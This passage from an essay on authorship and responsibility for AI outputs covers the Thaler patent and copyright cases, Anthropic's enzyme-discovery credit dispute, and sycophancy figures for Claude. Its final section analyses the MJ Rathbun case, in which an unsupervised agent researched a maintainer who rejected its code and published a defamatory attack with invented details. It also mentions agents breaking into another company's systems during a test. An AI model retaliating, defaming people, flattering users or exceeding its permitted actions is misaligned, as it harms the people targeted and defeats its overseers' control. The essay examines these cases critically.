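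A model can also fail because the document's requirements conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, looked for such conflicts by giving twelve models scenarios that forced a choice between two values. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong disagreement tended to indicate a problem in the rules, such as a contradiction or an ambiguity. When the rules have such a problem, it makes little sense to say that the model broke its makers' rule, since the makers had not decided what the rule required.

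Anthropic has measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the figures, which the company published in 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

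It is hard to judge how much praise a spiritual insight deserves, so the last figure may reflect the classifier as much as Claude. But the pattern is plausible. In a conversation about a marriage, the model gets only one side of the story and can't check it, and agreeing is the easiest way to please the user. The user can't easily check the answer either, and seems unlikely to give a thumbs-down for being told they were right.

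## The Thaler cases: who is the author or inventor of what an AI produces

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, said that his AI systems had produced a picture and two inventions, and that he had created none of them. Unlike OpenAI, which had to explain why its model did something nobody at the company wanted, Thaler thought the results were worth protecting and wanted to own the rights to them. Courts in several countries therefore had to decide whether a picture can have an author, or an invention an inventor, when the only person involved denies creating it.

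### Two inventions and a picture

Thaler named a system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container with a fractal surface and of a lamp that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. He credited the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* to a system he called the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he listed the machine as the only author in his application to the US Copyright Office, wrote that it had created the work autonomously, and claimed only to be the owner.

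In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, decided the case on the wording of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual" who invented or discovered something. The Supreme Court had held, in a case about another statute, that this word ordinarily means a human being. The Patent Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never as "itself". The judges therefore didn't have to decide what inventing is or whether DABUS had done it. They added that they were not ruling on inventions people make with an AI's help.

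The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. Under British law an inventor must be a person, so DABUS could not be one. Thaler also argued that because he owned DABUS, he owned whatever it produced, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, answered that this rule covers only physical things, and an invention isn't one. He added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

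In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a patent application that named Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, so the judges inferred the meaning from what the Act provides for authors. An author owns the copyright from the start, and a machine can't own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and the author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. These provisions don't fit a program, and the Act treats machines as things that authors use. The reasoning rests on the Act's provisions as a whole, so it would exclude a machine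 from authorship however good its work was.

In court Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and run the machine. This was probably his best argument, but the judges refused to consider it because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. He had instead told the Office that he was not the author.

On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls this the end of the road for Thaler, at least for now. A refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but doesn't endorse its reasoning. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, Thaler's petition concerned works to which no person had made a direct, traditional contribution as an author. Most people who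 use an image generator would say they contributed something, and the courts in Thaler's cases didn't decide whether they are right.

### An idea in someone's mind

In American patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a company's scientists had thought of using AZT, a failed cancer drug, against HIV, and government scientists then tested it for them. The Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists had conceived the treatment before the results came back, because conception doesn't require knowing that the idea will work.

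In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the same court considered the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Biologists knew the gene must exist and had ideas about how to find it, but the court held that nobody had conceived it until somebody isolated it, because before then no one could say what it was. Some inventions, then, are conceived only when they are made.

An invention can also be accidental. In 1856 William Perkin, an eighteen-year-old English chemist, was trying to make quinine and got a dark sludge instead. He noticed that it dyed silk purple, and he patented the dye. Perkin had not foreseen this result, but he recognised what he had. American courts require such recognition, so a chemist who produces a new substance by accident and doesn't notice that it is new has not invented it.

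The US Patent Office has changed how it applies the concept of conception to inventions made with AI. In February 2024 it adapted a test for joint inventors, which required that a person had contributed significantly to the invention. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The Office now reasons that an AI system is not a person, so a scientist who works alone with one has no co-inventor and the test for joint inventors does not apply. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention.

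Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a compound that kills a particular fungus, and the system returns a formula with an explanation of why it should work. After reading it, the chemist has a definite idea of the complete invention. If a colleague had supplied the formula, the colleague would be the inventor. But if the system is like Perkin's flask, nobody had the idea before the chemist did, which supports the chemist's claim to be the inventor. The requirement that the idea be formed in a human mind may count against that claim, because the chemist seems to have learned the idea rather than formed it. Thaler could have tested whether such a claim would succeed by saying that he had recognised the value of DABUS's lamp, but he told the patent offices that he had conceived nothing.

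### Control over what the picture shows

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so the corresponding question is who determined the expression. The classic American case is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the picture argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the author because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume, the background and the light.

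The second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concluded that with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. One example is a prompt for a picture of a cat in a dressing gown, wearing glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. The prompt left the cat's breed, colouring and pose to the system, which also added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office thinks that rewriting a prompt many times makes no difference, because the user still only accepts the system's interpretation. But a user who uploads their own drawing can be the author of the parts that remain visible in the output, and a user who edits or arranges the output can be the author of those edits or that arrangement.

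Jason Allen is challenging this view in court. Brooks (2026), in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, describes how he used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it. Allen argues that so many prompts must meet the standard of originality, and that Midjourney is a creative tool like Sarony's camera. The Office replies that the system determined the final expression and that time and effort are no substitute for authorship. It also says he could have registered only the changes he made afterwards. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the case was still pending on 25 November 2026, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

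The camera is a better comparison than the Office allows. A tourist who photographs the Eiffel Tower with a phone makes very few of the choices Sarony made, yet the snapshot normally gets copyright, while Allen's image gets none even though he made hundreds of choices. The Office can answer that the tourist's few choices directly fix what is in the frame, while Allen's went through a system that filled in everything he did not specify.

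But users leave details open for different reasons. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 interactive AI systems, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) point out that a user may not care about a detail, may have a definite answer in mind but not have said so, or may only find out what they want when they see the alternatives. Someone who has a scene in mind and rejects image after image until one matches ends up with an image they intended, even if the system drew every line, while someone who accepts the first attractive result has intended much less. A count of prompts doesn't distinguish these two people. A record of what each side proposed and why the user rejected it might help, but Ram and colleagues found that systems rarely keep track of who contributed what.

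Courts in China have been more willing to recognise users as authors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court heard the case of a man named Li, who had sued a blogger for publishing, without permission, a picture of a young woman that Li had made with the program Stable Diffusion. The court held that Li was the author because he had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the program's parameters and adjusted them after seeing the first results, all of which expressed his aesthetic judgement. It ruled out the program because it isn't a person, and the program's designers because they had supplied a tool and had not intended to make this picture. The blogger had to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars.

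The Beijing judges and the US Copyright Office largely agree about what a user does, but they disagree about how much looking at an output, asking for changes and approving it counts toward authorship.

### Coins, paint and thunder

Art made using chance suggests that a result can be its maker's work even if the maker couldn't foresee it. The American composer John Cage wrote *Music of Changes* (1951) by tossing coins and using the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination, to select sounds, durations and volumes from charts. Hardly anyone denies that the piece is his, even though he couldn't have predicted a single bar.

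The Copyright Office's report considers a similar comparison with Jackson Pollock, who did not control where every drop of paint landed. It answers that Pollock chose the colours, number of layers and texture, and used his own body to carry out these choices. This is a fair description of Pollock, but it doesn't explain why Cage's music is his, since his hand only wrote down what the coins had determined. A better explanation is that Cage invented the procedure and filled in the charts, and the coins could select only from what he had put in them. Midjourney's users supply neither the material nor the procedure, although they can reject a result they dislike, which Cage chose not to do.

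By this standard, Allen has a weaker claim than Cage. Thaler's claim might have been stronger than Allen's, since he designed the Creativity Machine as well as running it. How strong would depend on how far he had also chosen the material it worked from. A court would have had to examine that if he had claimed to be the author from the start.

A person can also make an accident their own by approving of it afterwards. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an American case about engravings copied from old paintings, Judge Jerome Frank imagined a copyist whose hand slips because of poor eyesight or a clap of thunder. Frank wrote that if the copyist likes the result, he may adopt it and claim copyright in it. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, but many people find it intuitive, and it resembles the rule for Perkin's dye. If later approval is enough for the copyist, it is hard to see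 why it should never be enough for Allen.

The thunder changed a few strokes in a picture the copyist was already making, whereas Midjourney produced the whole picture. That seems to be a difference of degree, and 600 rounds of rejection and adjustment narrow it. The strongest reason to draw a firm line is practical. If approval were always enough for authorship, a company could generate a million images overnight, approve them all and sue anyone who later drew something too similar.

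Foresight is therefore the wrong test for both inventions and works. Even without foresight, Perkin has a good claim because he recognised what he had made, and so does Cage because he had set limits on the possible results. A person who did neither and only owned the machine would be in the position Thaler described on his forms.

### A by-law that ChatGPT drafted

If nobody is the author of *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, it may not be an artefact, because on the usual definition an artefact needs an author who intended to make something of that kind. Yet it looks like a picture, and people can hang it on a wall and argue about it.

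Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, discuss the same problem in law. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire act that the council had adopted. He had typed in a 49-word request and received the draft, with justifications, within seconds. He had kept this quiet because he thought the other councillors would otherwise refuse even to vote on it.

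Many legal philosophers hold that a legal text expresses the intention of whoever had the authority to issue it, and that interpreting the text means looking for that intention. Rabanos and Spaić think that ChatGPT produces legal texts without intending anything. They side with those who think intention has little or nothing to do with what makes a text law. People can read such a text, find rules in it and follow them, so on their view law doesn't need an author's intention. Their discussion of custom supports this, since lawyers already accept that many people's habits can create a rule that nobody set out to make.

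The same argument extends to other artefacts. If a food container is anything that is suitable for holding food and that people treat as a container, then Thaler's is one, whoever or whatever thought of it. This view is close to theories on which a thing's function comes from how people use and reproduce it. On such a view, an AI's output can become an artefact after it is produced, when people start to use it as one.

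The Brazilian case doesn't quite prove this. The councillors had not drafted the text, but they voted for it and intended to pass a law. The case shows that the person who makes a text law needn't have written it, which has always been true of politicians with speechwriters and legal staff. A Massachusetts bill, also drafted with ChatGPT's help, explicitly attributed any errors to its human authors and not to the language model.

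A clearer case of an artefact without an author would be one that nobody had approved either. Suppose a program posts recipes on a website without anyone checking them, and a thousand families cook from one. It would be perverse to deny that these families have a recipe. The argument from use correctly implies that they do, while the definition that requires an author is hard to apply here, unless whoever set up the website counts as the author of recipes they have never seen. But the argument doesn't establish who deserves credit for a good recipe or who should answer for one that makes people ill.

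### When nobody has earned the credit

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discuss the counterpart of a responsibility gap for good results. An achievement gap occurs when something valuable comes about but no person has done enough for it to count as their achievement.

Danaher and Nyholm build on the work of Gwen Bradford, who holds that an achievement involves a difficult process and a person who competently brings about the result. They consider how valuable the result is, how far it is due to the person's own ability, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation can maintain or even raise the value of the result while reducing the ability and effort that people put in. A doctor who confirms a machine's correct diagnosis has helped a patient, but has achieved less than one who worked out the diagnosis.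 Danaher and Nyholm worry mainly about the effect on working life, because achievement is one of the things that make work meaningful.

Blame often doesn't shrink at the same rate as credit. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that people who use a language model may deserve little credit for a good text and still deserve full blame for a bad one. Credit normally requires skill or hard work, but carelessness is enough for blame. A councillor who submits a machine's draft law without reading it would be at fault if it took away somebody's rights, but would earn very little praise if it turned out to be excellent.

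Allen fits this account fairly well. His 600 prompts took effort, persistence and some taste, so he achieved something and could deserve his state fair prize, even if the Copyright Office is right that he isn't the image's author. Thaler's case is odder, because building a machine that makes pictures is difficult and would be an achievement of his own, whatever he says about the pictures.

### Who found the enzymes

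In September 2026 a dispute over credit for a biological discovery tested these ideas. On 23 September Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes the search, which began when Anthropic's researchers asked for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of them in 21 hours, narrowing them to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found an odd repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside one of the genes. It identified the pattern's resemblance to CRISPR, counted the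 repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The enzyme was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, which includes the repeats and an additional protein. The company called these systems ARTs, and nobody yet knows what they do.

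Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". In 2023 a company he had advised filed for a patent that covers them and lists him as a co-inventor. His group had not published its findings but had used Claude for years, and he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with the model. He also said the group had found the repeats more than a year earlier, partly by analysing data from a 2022 experiment that Claude later used.

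Mestre worries that this material may have gone into training later models. Anthropic says that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used his work. Mestre acknowledges that it could be a coincidence, since many people in the field do similar things. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers already knew about these systems. This supports Mestre's claim to have been first, but it also means that the knowledge was not confined to his conversations with Claude.

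The enzymes are not artefacts, because viruses evolved them. Claude produced a description of them and a hypothesis about how the parts belong together. On the argument from use, this became a scientific finding when people could test it. Anthropic's scientists did, and found that the repeats give rise to a series of distinct short RNAs, a possibility the hypothesis had made worth checking. On this argument, it doesn't matter whether Claude intended anything. But it also doesn't matter whether Claude reasoned its way to the finding or was guided to it partly by Mestre's work, which is the question Mestre considers most important.

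The idea of an achievement gap is more useful here, although the answer depends on what happened. Suppose first that Claude found the pattern independently. Anthropic's scientists chose the question, supplied five example enzymes and did the experiments, and other staff built the model. Those are achievements, but noticing the repeats was apparently the hard part, and no person at Anthropic did that, so to this extent there is a gap in the company's discovery. There is no gap in Mestre's discovery, because his group seems to have reached the same result through years of difficult work. Scientists who reach a result separately can each have achieved it, even if most of the recognition customarily goes to whoever publishes first.

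If Claude had instead drawn on Mestre's work, there would be no achievement gap. People would have earned the credit that went to a machine and the company that sells it. The claim that an AI did something on its own therefore needs evidence, whether the result is good or bad. The scientists did not publish their exact prompts, and Mestre says that without a closer look at what the agents did, nobody can be sure whether his research guided them.

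Anthropic's description of the discovery could also cause the company trouble if it seeks a patent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented in the United States, but a gene-editing tool based on these systems could qualify, and the application would have to name a person who conceived it. If agents working with little direction also produced the tool, Anthropic would have to choose between advertising what Claude can do alone and showing that one of its scientists had the idea.

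## The MJ Rathbun agent: an attack that nobody admits to ordering

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published its most famous article, an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Thaler and Anthropic wanted people to know what their machines had done, but the person who ran MJ Rathbun has stayed anonymous and claims not to know why the agent wrote the article. If the operator is telling the truth, no human ordered, approved or read the article before it appeared.

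### The rejected code

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes how the dispute began. He helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. The library has about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project so many poor contributions that the maintainers began to require a human to show that they understood any new code. When the Rathbun account submitted a request for a small change to make the library faster, Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an agent and closed the request.

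Shambaugh later gave another reason. He had found, measured and written up the improvement himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He left it open so that a beginner could learn from it, and he thought this effort would be wasted on an agent. The maintainers then decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to justify the change, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

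The agent replied with a link to an article on its own blog. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The article, about 1,100 words long, claimed that Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it went through his own contributions for signs of hypocrisy. Shambaugh says it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as facts. A second article listed lessons from the episode, such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

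The agent then apologised in the discussion of the code and on its blog, but it left the original article online and kept sending code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's article rather than to his account or the full discussion.

### What the operator admitted

The operator waited six days before coming forward. In the statement Shambaugh published, they call the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They used OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer with very little supervision. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could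 see everything the agent did.

The operator told the agent to set itself timed reminders to look for projects, write fixes and answer comments. They also told it to keep a blog, which saved them from reading its messages. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or seeing the article beforehand. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably missing a "not". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

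OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. The agent was also not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". Nothing in the file mentioned attacking people, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. It was a page of plain English, without the elaborate tricks people often need to get past a model's training when they want it to misbehave.

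So at least four parties contributed to the article:

- **The models' developers** trained systems that would write it. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites.
- **OpenClaw's makers** supplied the software that let a model act unsupervised, and a default file inviting the agent to rewrite its own instructions.
- **The operator** gave the agent its task, its accounts and its blog, and repeatedly told it to deal with people by itself.
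- **The agent** researched Shambaugh, wrote the text and put it online, unless the operator is lying.

### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh considers three explanations and estimates the probability of each. The estimates are his alone, and he is the victim, but he sets out the evidence for each.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval at 75 per cent. He found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours into that period. The agent had also published long articles faster than a person could have researched and written them. These articles read like AI text, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and uses a different kind of apostrophe.

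Within this explanation, Shambaugh thinks the operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human, but other lines look machine-written, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" got into the file. Shambaugh suspects that both happened.

He puts the chance that the operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it, at 20 per cent. Nobody can check the operator's story, and the only record of the agent's activity is what it did on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The 59 hours show that something worked through the night, but the operator could have messaged it at any time.

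The remaining 5 per cent covers the possibility that a person only pretended to be an agent, or had a chatbot write the article. Such pretence would not be unusual. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

If the operator ordered the article, the attack was the operator's act and the agent was a ghostwriter. In terms of triadic agency, the operator was the commissioning user. If there was no agent, a person attacked Shambaugh and blamed a machine. By Shambaugh's own figures, there is a one in four chance that one of these two cases is true and a human being intended the attack.

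In the other three quarters, the party that acted is not the party at fault. If the operator wrote the combative file and then stopped watching, their carelessness made such an article fairly predictable. If the agent wrote the worst lines itself, more of the explanation lies with OpenClaw's makers, who encouraged it to edit the file, and the operator's main failing was not reading it. But in any version that includes an agent, a person decided to leave it running for days after the attack. The case is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap, because a person is to blame even though they haven't been identified.

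Shambaugh says it makes little difference whether a person or the agent was behind the attack, since either way one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. He is right about the danger to others, but the difference matters a great deal when judging what the operator did. If a dog had bitten Shambaugh, we would likewise need to know whether its owner had set it on him or left the gate open.

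### One agent, described twice

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give three criteria for agency, none of which requires a mind. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to something outside it. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

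They add that these questions have no answer until we choose a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. For example, software that learns looks adaptable to someone who sees only how it behaves, but someone who can read the code sees that it follows fixed rules, including rules for learning.

We can apply the criteria to MJ Rathbun at two levels. The first includes only what the public saw: the code, the comments and the articles. The second also includes the instruction file, the reminders, the operator's messages and the models.

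| Criterion | Public acts only | File, reminders, messages and models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes. It answers people, and they answer back. | Yes. |
| Autonomous | Yes. It starts work that nobody visibly asked for. | Doubtful. Reminders start the work, and the operator told it to set them. |
| Adaptable | Yes. It attacks, then apologises. | It depends on whether the file is part of the agent. |

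At the public level, the agent meets all three criteria. A person pretending to be an agent would meet them too, so at this level we can't use the criteria to determine which of Shambaugh's explanations is true.

The answer about adaptability is less clear at the more detailed level. Suppose the agent is in state *s* and receives an input *x*, such as a rejected request. A rule *f* determines its next state, and the rule depends on *m*, the text of the instruction file:

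*s*′ = *f*ₘ(*s*, *x*)

If the agent edits the file, *m* changes, so the rule changes and the agent is adaptable. But we could also count the file as part of the agent's state, which is then the pair (*s*, *m*), and one fixed rule determines how both parts change. The computer is the same, but on this description the agent is not adaptable.

One might object that a theory with such flexible verdicts is useless, because an operator who wants to blame the agent will choose the level at which it looks most independent. Floridi and Sanders can answer that an observer has to state the level and that it should suit the purpose. A maintainer deciding whether to block an account needs to know only how the account behaves. Anyone trying to find out who was at fault needs to see the file and the messages, and an argument about fault that leaves them out is made at the wrong level. This is a good answer,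 but it means that the verdict depends largely on the observer's purpose, and that calling the system an agent settles very little about the operator.

Floridi and Sanders conclude from their criteria that an artificial agent that can cause good or evil is accountable, meaning that it is the source of what it did and that people may correct, disconnect or delete it. They don't consider it responsible, because that would require intentions and other mental states. Shambaugh sought a sanction of this kind when he asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account, which is no longer active, as a public record. Shutting down one agent does little to restrain an anonymous operator, who can start another under a new name in an afternoon.

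### Acting without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) extends this position to language models, which he says don't think, reason or understand. They process the form of texts statistically, and their results are often as good as those people get by understanding what the texts mean. In Floridi's view, engineers have now separated the ability to act successfully from intelligence. People used to assume that anything able to act successfully in so many situations, whether an animal, a spirit or a god, must be intelligent.

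He does not count everything that has an effect as an agent of this kind. A wave makes a difference but can't learn to make a better one, whereas a language model can, because its developers use rewards to improve its behaviour.

If Floridi is right, MJ Rathbun could write an effective attack without resenting anything or knowing what a reputation is. That seems the most natural reading of the agent's article. Its talk of prejudice and gatekeeping follows a pattern common in human quarrels online, and about a quarter of the commenters found it persuasive anyway. On Floridi's view, an agent can do harm without malice, so we can't infer from the harm that MJ Rathbun was malicious.

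His evidence that such systems have no intelligence is weaker. He describes ChatGPT failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and he mentions trouble with simple arithmetic and logic. Later models do much better on such questions, and he himself noted that particular errors soon disappear. His thesis therefore has to rely on the claim that processing the form of a text can never amount to understanding it, which many philosophers dispute. The more modest claim, that effective action doesn't prove understanding, holds however well models answer such questions.

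### Full responsibility for everyone

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Floridi considers harms that arise from many actions, none of them good or bad in itself. He proposes that everyone in the network that caused such a harm should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended, though this default can be overridden.

Floridi takes part of the idea from strict liability, the legal rule that makes someone answer for a harm even if they weren't at fault. He takes another part from the training of neural networks, in which software traces an error back through the network and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. He wants responsibility to pass back through a network of people and machines in the same way, until the network stops producing the harm. Everybody also has to know the rule in advance, and know that the others know it, so that they have a reason to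 take care and to watch one another.

In the Rathbun case, this would mean tracing the article back to everyone who contributed to it and holding each of them fully responsible. The models' developers might train them to refuse to attack private individuals when working as agents as well as in chat. OpenClaw's makers might remove the invitation to edit the file, or have the software ask for a human's approval before it publishes anything about a named person. The operator would have to read what the agent wrote. Holding the agent responsible could only mean changing its file or switching it off. Nobody would first have to settle which of Shambaugh's explanations is true.

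But the network also includes Shambaugh. The agent would have had no code to send without his write-up and nothing to complain about without his refusal. A rule that counted only causes would make him fully responsible for an attack on himself. The default would have to be overridden in his case, and the natural reason is that he did nothing wrong. But that reason brings back the question of fault, which the rule was meant to avoid.

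It also seems unfair to hold a programmer who gave away free software as responsible as the person who ignored the agent for days. Floridi's defenders can reply that full responsibility doesn't mean full blame. Its purpose is to get people to repair the network, and people can have a duty to repair something even if they weren't to blame for breaking it. They can also point out that we already hold manufacturers responsible for defective products in this way. That comparison works well for companies that sell access to models, since they earn money from the risk and can insure against it, but less well for volunteers, who can do neither.

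Another objection is that the rule weakens deterrence, because people have less reason to be careful if the careful and the careless are equally responsible. The reply is that care makes harm rarer, so a careful person has to answer for it less often.

An invented example shows why Floridi might want everyone to bear full responsibility rather than a share of it. Suppose four contributors could each add a check on what the agent publishes. A check would cost 10 and reduce the expected harm by 30. If the four split the cost of any harm equally, a contributor who added the check would save only 7.50, so none of them would add it. If each had to answer for the whole harm, that contributor would save 30 and so would add it. But then all four might add a check, spending 40 in total to prevent harm worth 30, or they might stop making such software.

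Neither version deters someone whom nobody can find. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and that no central body can shut the agents down. By contrast, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, at least one company could trace and contain them. A rule that makes everyone responsible would in practice fall on those who can be found, and the anonymous operator would escape it.

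A mistake by the news site Ars Technica shows how much easier it is to deal with a fault when people know who was responsible. Its article about the Rathbun affair included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI used by a reporter had made up. The site admitted this, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the statement. Shambaugh sees this as a sign that the system works, since readers knew whom to be unhappy with. Hardly anyone needed a theory of agency to decide whether the reporter or the software was to blame. He wants laws that make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. In the Rathbun case, such laws would help more than making everyone responsible, because the fault was fairly easy to describe but the operator was hard to find.

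According to a comment from the agent's own account, operators are less responsible than employers because an employer can retrain or dismiss somebody, while an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. In fact, the operator could have taken away the agent's access to the blog, required approval for each article or turned the agent off. An operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over an employee, which is a reason to expect more of the operator.

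### Reasons to deny that it was an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's formula and call language models intelligence without agency, since the models draw on the collective intelligence that people have put into writing. They set three conditions for an autonomous agent. It must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have its own norms, which come from what it needs to survive. And it must itself be the source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it needs food to survive, and it propels itself.

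Language models fail the first two conditions because people keep them running and developers choose what counts as success. They partly fail the third because a model does nothing until it gets some text. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that extra software can bring a model closer to the third condition. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. Similarly, according to Rathbun's file, the agent wakes up fresh each session and its files are its memory.

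MJ Rathbun is also a harder case than a plain chatbot because it is allowed to rewrite its own file, which looks like a step towards having its own norms. If it added "Don't stand down" itself, it was acting on a rule that no person had given it. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the agent had nothing at stake in keeping the rule. A bacterium dies if it ignores sugar, but the agent would have kept running just as well with a milder file. This difference is real, but it matters more to a theory of life than to Shambaugh, whose reputation was at risk either way.

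Barandiaran and Almendros are more interested in how language models change human agency. When a program keeps completing someone's sentences in that person's own style, the writer may accept words as their own that they neither wrote nor quite intended. They call this "midtended" agency, because the machine contributes while the person's intention is still forming. MJ Rathbun's operator sent a few words at a time and let the agent do the writing, so the term doesn't fit that case, but their warning about what happens when people step back does. In a chat, a person can ignore a bad answer, but an agent builds on its mistakes. If each step goes right 98 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that fifty steps all go right is about 36 per cent.

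Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, tests Floridi and Sanders's criteria on the arms of an octopus. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. An arm can respond to what it touches without input from the brain, it stores patterns of movement, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after amputation. He concludes that the arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, yet we don't call it an agent. When an arm brings food to the octopus's mouth, we can say it is fetching. If a severed arm made the same movement, it might only be twitching. The movement counts as fetching because of its role in the life of the whole animal, which both sets goals and pursues them. In the same way, he argues, an AI system's behaviour counts as an action only in relation to the people who use it.

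One could object that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of sailing the ship, yet sailors are agents. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can see a sailor's turn of the wheel as intentional without knowing what the rest of the crew is doing, whereas a compass has no purpose apart from the people who read it.

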